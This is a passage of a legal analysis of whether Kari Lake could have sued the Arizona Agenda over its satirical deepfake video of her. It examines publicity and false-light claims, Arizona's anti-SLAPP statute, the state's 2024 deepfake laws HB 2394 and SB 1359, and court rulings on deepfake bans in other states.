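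Lake's claim would have been strongest if the newsletter had used the same likeness in a plain subscription advertisement, with no lesson about deepfakes. The Arizona Court of Appeals considered a similar case in *Canas, et al. v. Bay Entertainment, et al* (Swann, 2021), in which a country-and-western bar had allegedly used photographs of professional models in 256 social media advertisements without their consent. The court revived the models' suit, which a lower court had dismissed, and confirmed that civilians have a right of publicity. It also let the models pursue a claim for false light, which covers highly offensive misrepresentations of a person, because the advertisements implied that they endorsed the bar. The court did not decide whether the models should win.

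A small "AI-generated" label might not have protected such an advertisement from a legal claim. It would have weakened a claim of false endorsement, but the newsletter would still have been using Lake's face to sell subscriptions. An advertisement saying "We made a deepfake of Kari Lake. Subscribe to learn how" would have been much safer because it truthfully describes the newsletter's own coverage.

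### The law against suits meant to silence speech

Even a weak lawsuit can ruin a small newsroom. Arizona, like most states, lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits meant to silence them, known as strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). Until 2022, Arizona's law protected only people petitioning the government, but it now also covers the press.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-751. Strategic actions against public participation*, the defendant must first produce evidence that the suit was substantially motivated by a desire to deter, prevent or punish the lawful exercise of a constitutional right. The judge must then dismiss the suit unless the plaintiff can justify it under existing law or offer a reasonable argument for changing that law. A defendant who succeeds may recover legal fees. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in its guide *Arizona*,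 calls the requirement to prove motive restrictive.

Lake had already tried to use this law herself. Stephen Richer, the official who kept Maricopa County's voter records, had sued her for claiming that he sabotaged the 2022 election. In August 2023 she and lawyers from Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic asked the judge to dismiss the case. The clinic's director, Gregg Leslie, told The State Press, the university's student newspaper, that Richer "definitely was trying to stop her speech". But Judge Adleman found no initial evidence of an improper purpose, according to Law & Crime, and held that a social media post by Richer about the suit was not enough. Richer's lawyers at Kramer Levin reported that Lake's appeals failed and that she conceded liability.

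The newsletter would have had somewhat better evidence of motive than Lake did. Ross had demanded that it remove the videos and never publish anything similar, so it could argue that Lake wanted to stop its speech. She would have replied that she wanted to protect her likeness, and that the law covers only lawful speech. Judges had little guidance for settling such a dispute. As of January 2024, no appeals court had ruled on the amended law, according to MLRC's *Controversial Politician Kari Lake Loses Anti-SLAPP Motion, Showing Flaws in Arizona Statute* (2024).

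Proving Lake's motive would probably not have been enough for the newsletter. She could have survived the next step with a reasonable legal argument, even a losing one, and the ruling for Cher gave her one. The state's anti-SLAPP law would not have applied to a Lanham Act claim in federal court. It also would not have applied to a suit that asked only for the removal of the videos, because the only civil suits it covers are those for more than nominal damages. But American judges are very reluctant to order a publisher to take down political speech, and the newsletter would have had a stronger defence against a removal suit than the anti-SLAPP law offered against a suit for damages.

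## Whether Arizona's 2024 deepfake laws would have covered the video

Neither law existed when the newsletter published the video on 22 March 2024. Governor Katie Hobbs signed House Bill 2394 on 21 May, according to Howard Fischer's *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'* (2024), and approved *Senate Bill 1359* (Arizona Legislature, 2024) on 29 May. The video did not prompt either bill. The House had an amended version of House Bill 2394 in February, and a House committee had already rewritten Senate Bill 1359 by 21 March.

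Arizona laws do not apply to earlier events unless the legislature expressly says so, and here it did not. House Bill 2394 took effect on 4 June, according to the law firm Orrick. The video was still online then, so Lake might have argued that the newsletter was republishing it every day, but American judges generally treat a web page as published once, when it first goes up. So the laws could have helped her only if they had been in force in March.

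### The definition in House Bill 2394

House Bill 2394 lets any Arizona citizen, not just a candidate, sue over a "digital impersonation". The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* sets five requirements, all of which Lake would have had to meet.

The video easily meets two of the requirements. The maker must have used AI to replace one person's likeness or voice with another's, or to otherwise simulate a likeness or voice. A cloned voice is enough, so the amount of face swapping in the clips doesn't matter. Lake also didn't make the video and apparently didn't consent to it.

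Intent is harder to assess. The maker must have meant to deceive people, or to lead reasonable viewers to believe that the content was authentic. Lake could have pointed to the false introduction and to Stephenson's evident hope that readers would fall for the trick. But the staff wanted to fool readers for only a few seconds. The legislature set no minimum duration, so a judge could rule either way. It told judges to read the section narrowly, in favour of open discussion of public matters, which would help the newsletter.

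The video must also be convincing enough to make reasonable viewers believe that Lake really said those things. The full video is not convincing enough, because the fake Lake says she is a deepfake. A copy that ended before she said so probably would be, at least for viewers who didn't know what the newsletter usually wrote about her.

Lake would most likely have lost on the last requirement, that the video not be commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression. She would have had to prove that it was none of these, when it was plainly commentary on AI in elections and a joke at her expense. A judge cannot find that a fake is a digital impersonation without deciding whether it counts as satire, even though Alexander Kolodin, the Republican representative who wrote the bill, told Fischer that his approach sidestepped that question.

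### Disclosure or obviousness

A plaintiff whose video fits the definition must still prove that someone published it without her consent. She must also prove either that the publisher did not reasonably convey to the audience that the video was a digital impersonation or of disputed authenticity, or that it would not have been obvious to a reasonable person that the video was a digital impersonation. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*, a summary for legislators, also presents these as alternatives. Adding a label therefore does not automatically protect a publisher, because a tiny label might not make the fake obvious.

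Lake probably could not have proved either about the full video, given the reveal and the article around it. Her best argument would have been that the disclosure came too late for people who scrolled away before it, but the legislature didn't require a disclosure to come first.

### What Lake could have won

Even if Lake had won a suit under this law, she could have obtained only declaratory relief, a court's formal statement of the facts or of the parties' rights, without an order to pay or to remove anything. Judges can order removal or damages only when the fake is sexual, the plaintiff is not a public figure, and the publisher knew that it was fake or failed to correct it within 21 days of finding out. The video was not sexual and Lake, a Senate candidate, was a public figure, so she could not have used this law to get what her lawyer demanded in his letter.

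Kolodin limited the remedy to a declaration because he didn't want judges on a two-day schedule to order anything taken down. A declaration also avoids the problem of forcing someone in another state to remove a post. Candidates could use the ruling in their campaigns instead. This remedy makes sense when the public is unsure whether a video is real, as in Kolodin's example of a fake Joe Biden announcing a military draft. Nobody needed a judge to decide whether the Lake video was real, because the newsletter had said it wasn't.

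To get a quick ruling, a plaintiff must prove the whole case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", and show a reason for urgency, such as an election within 180 days for the office the plaintiff is seeking. Lake could have relied on the 30 July primary, which was 130 days away on 22 March, but not on the general election, which was 228 days away.

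A judge must rule within two working days of receiving the papers. If Lake's papers had reached a judge on Friday 22 March, the ruling would have been due by Tuesday 26 March, after the videos had already spread widely. Without urgency, she could still have sought an ordinary declaration within two years. The legislature left other legal claims intact, so she would have kept her stronger argument, about the commercial use of her likeness.

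### Senate Bill 1359

The legislature originally numbered both laws section 16-1023. Senate Bill 1359 is now the Arizona Legislature's *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*, with a new heading and only small changes in wording. House Bill 2394 kept its number and wording.

Senate Bill 1359 applies only within 90 days before an election in which the candidate is on the ballot. For the 2024 primary, that period began on 1 May, so the newsletter published the video 40 days too early for the law to cover it.

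If the Arizona Agenda had published the same video in October, Lake would have faced other obstacles. The law covers a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", which requires both a plan to mislead reasonable people and an intent to injure the candidate's reputation. The staff did want to embarrass Lake a little. But inventing her fondness for a local newsletter hardly seems like an attempt to injure her reputation, and the staff could argue that their real purpose was to teach readers about deepfakes. The law also exempts satire and parody, although it lacks House Bill 2394's broader protection for commentary and criticism.

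A "clear and conspicuous" disclosure that the media includes AI content also avoids liability. The fake Lake's statement was clear, but it is less certain that it was conspicuous, because it was spoken only once, partway through the video, and the legislature set no rules about size, position or timing. A permanent on-screen label would have removed that doubt.

It is also unclear who would have been liable. The law applies to a "creator", someone who uses AI or other digital technology to generate the fake, and who then distributes it. But a friend of Stephenson's made the clips, and the newsletter published them. A judge might well treat them as having acted together, though someone who only reposts a fake seems to be outside the law.

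The bill pending on the day before the video was much harsher. The Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359* describes a version that would have made violations a crime, covered people who only sponsored or distributed a fake, and let candidates seek court orders against publication. It would also have exempted news websites and periodicals that clearly identified the media as AI-generated, which fits the Agenda well. A House committee voted to remove the criminal penalties and the news exemption together.

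What replaced the criminal penalties is a fine borrowed from the rules on late campaign finance reports. The Arizona Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension* sets it at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. Someone who distributed an unlabelled deepfake for the full 90 days would owe:

15 × $10 + 75 × $25 = $150 + $1,875 = $2,025

Fines in 2024 could not have totaled more than about $1,400, because the law took effect no earlier than September. A small newsletter would notice a fine of that size, but a well-funded campaign could treat it as a minor advertising cost.

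### Whether the laws are constitutional

Marilyn Rodriguez, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Arizona, told legislators that deepfake restrictions of this kind would not survive in court. Fischer reports in *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising* that she argued the First Amendment protects even false speech, and that using new technology to produce it does not change that. The state may punish fraud, harassment, extortion, threats and lies about how to vote, but not speech that merely misleads people about a candidate.

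Kolodin agreed that false speech is protected but said the problem was impersonation: "It's like if you signed my name on a loan document." Rodriguez conceded that impersonation was an issue but wanted safeguards, such as requiring proof of intent to defraud, as Arizona's existing criminal impersonation law does.

Kolodin's comparison captures how faking Lake's voice to say she loves the newsletter differs from writing that she does, because the fake appears to be her own statement. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case that protected a man who lied about winning a military medal, the justices also accepted laws against posing as a government official. But a forged signature on a loan is a crime because someone uses it to get money, which is close to the safeguard Rodriguez asked for. The comparison fits the Lake video badly because its maker disclosed the forgery before anyone could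 rely on it.

Federal judges have mostly taken Rodriguez's side. The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began after Christopher Kohls, a social media personality, made a parody advertisement in which Kamala Harris, in a cloned voice, called herself a "diversity hire". California's AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election content of this kind and allowed lawsuits over it. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law. He accepted that the state had a valid interest in honest elections. But a law that restricts speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means, and he thought answering a fake with more speech was better than suppressing it.

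Mendez made the ban on enforcement permanent in August 2025. California had allowed satirists to post deepfakes if they labelled them, but he objected that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred its enforcement on a different ground, Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California's appeal was pending in March 2026, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm representing the platform X. The Section 230 question matters little for Arizona, which exempted platforms from both of its laws.

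In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Minnesota's ban has survived so far. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to block it because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask.

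A Montana ruling is more worrying for Senate Bill 1359 because both laws rely on disclosure. Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and a federal judge found it likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Opponents of the group that sued had filed complaints about its AI-generated mailers. The group's lawyers at HLLI say that the state's election regulator did not concede that the mailers were protected satire until the day before a hearing. A satire exemption therefore does not stop people from filing complaints, though it may eventually defeat them.

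In *Don't California My Arizona*, the lawyers Wilson and Woynerowski argue that Arizona's laws are narrow enough to survive a court challenge. Their argument is reasonable for Senate Bill 1359, which exempts satire even without a label, requires proof of intent to injure, and carries small fines. But they also praise Arizona's "success", though no court appears to have ruled on either law. They also misdescribe House Bill 2394, writing that a plaintiff must prove either a lack of consent or a lack of disclosure, when the plaintiff must always prove a lack of consent.

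In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau are more pessimistic. They reviewed state laws on political deepfakes, including mandatory disclaimers and exemptions for satire, and concluded that most face significant First Amendment hurdles. They would prefer that AI companies watermark their tools' output and that platforms label it.

The validity of Arizona's two laws should probably be judged separately. Senate Bill 1359 makes people add words to political speech or pay a fine, which is what troubled the judge in California. House Bill 2394 mostly lets a judge declare that a video is fake, and the video stays up. A publisher still has to defend a lawsuit, but that is a much lighter burden than a ban.

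### The laws in use

Neither law has had much practical effect. Kolodin said in October 2025 that nobody had needed to enforce his law during the 2024 election, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025). He took this as a reason to wait before passing more legislation. The Senate's Democratic leader, Priya Sundareshan, doubted that either law would deter anyone.

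That month a six-second deepfake showed Hobbs promising that voters wouldn't recognise their state by the end of her next term. It drew more than 10,000 views after a Republican senator reposted it. The Arizona Capitol Times reports that the clip broke neither law. It clearly didn't break Senate Bill 1359, because the election was more than a year away. Whether it broke House Bill 2394 is less clear, because the 180-day limit applies only to quick rulings. Hobbs could have asked for an ordinary declaration, though she would have had to prove that the clip wasn't satire.

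A closer parallel to the Lake video, which was also a fake endorsement, appeared in September 2026. Images on social media showed Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, supporting Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Rummel and Barchenger report in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker* that Austin said the images, from a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs", were fake. The Arizona Agenda called "deepfakes for Biggs" a sad campaign in the subtitle of *Can Nez really win?* (L'Heureux, 2026).

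Gomez (2026), in *Turning Point USA is Behind the "Democrats for Biggs" Signs*, traced the related yard signs to Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, but that does not establish who made the images. Swarner (2026), in *There’s a problem with these ‘Democrats for Biggs’ signs*, describes one image as an AI-generated photo that the lawmaker never posed for.

House Bill 2394 fits this dispute far better than Lake's. If the images carried no disclosure, a declaration would have given voters information that the publisher had not, and an endorsement presented seriously is harder to defend as satire. Senate Bill 1359 might also have applied, since the images appeared within 90 days of the November election. But Austin would have had to be on the ballot, and someone would have had to prove that the maker wanted to damage Austin's reputation and not simply to win votes for Biggs. There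 is no known lawsuit or fine over the images.
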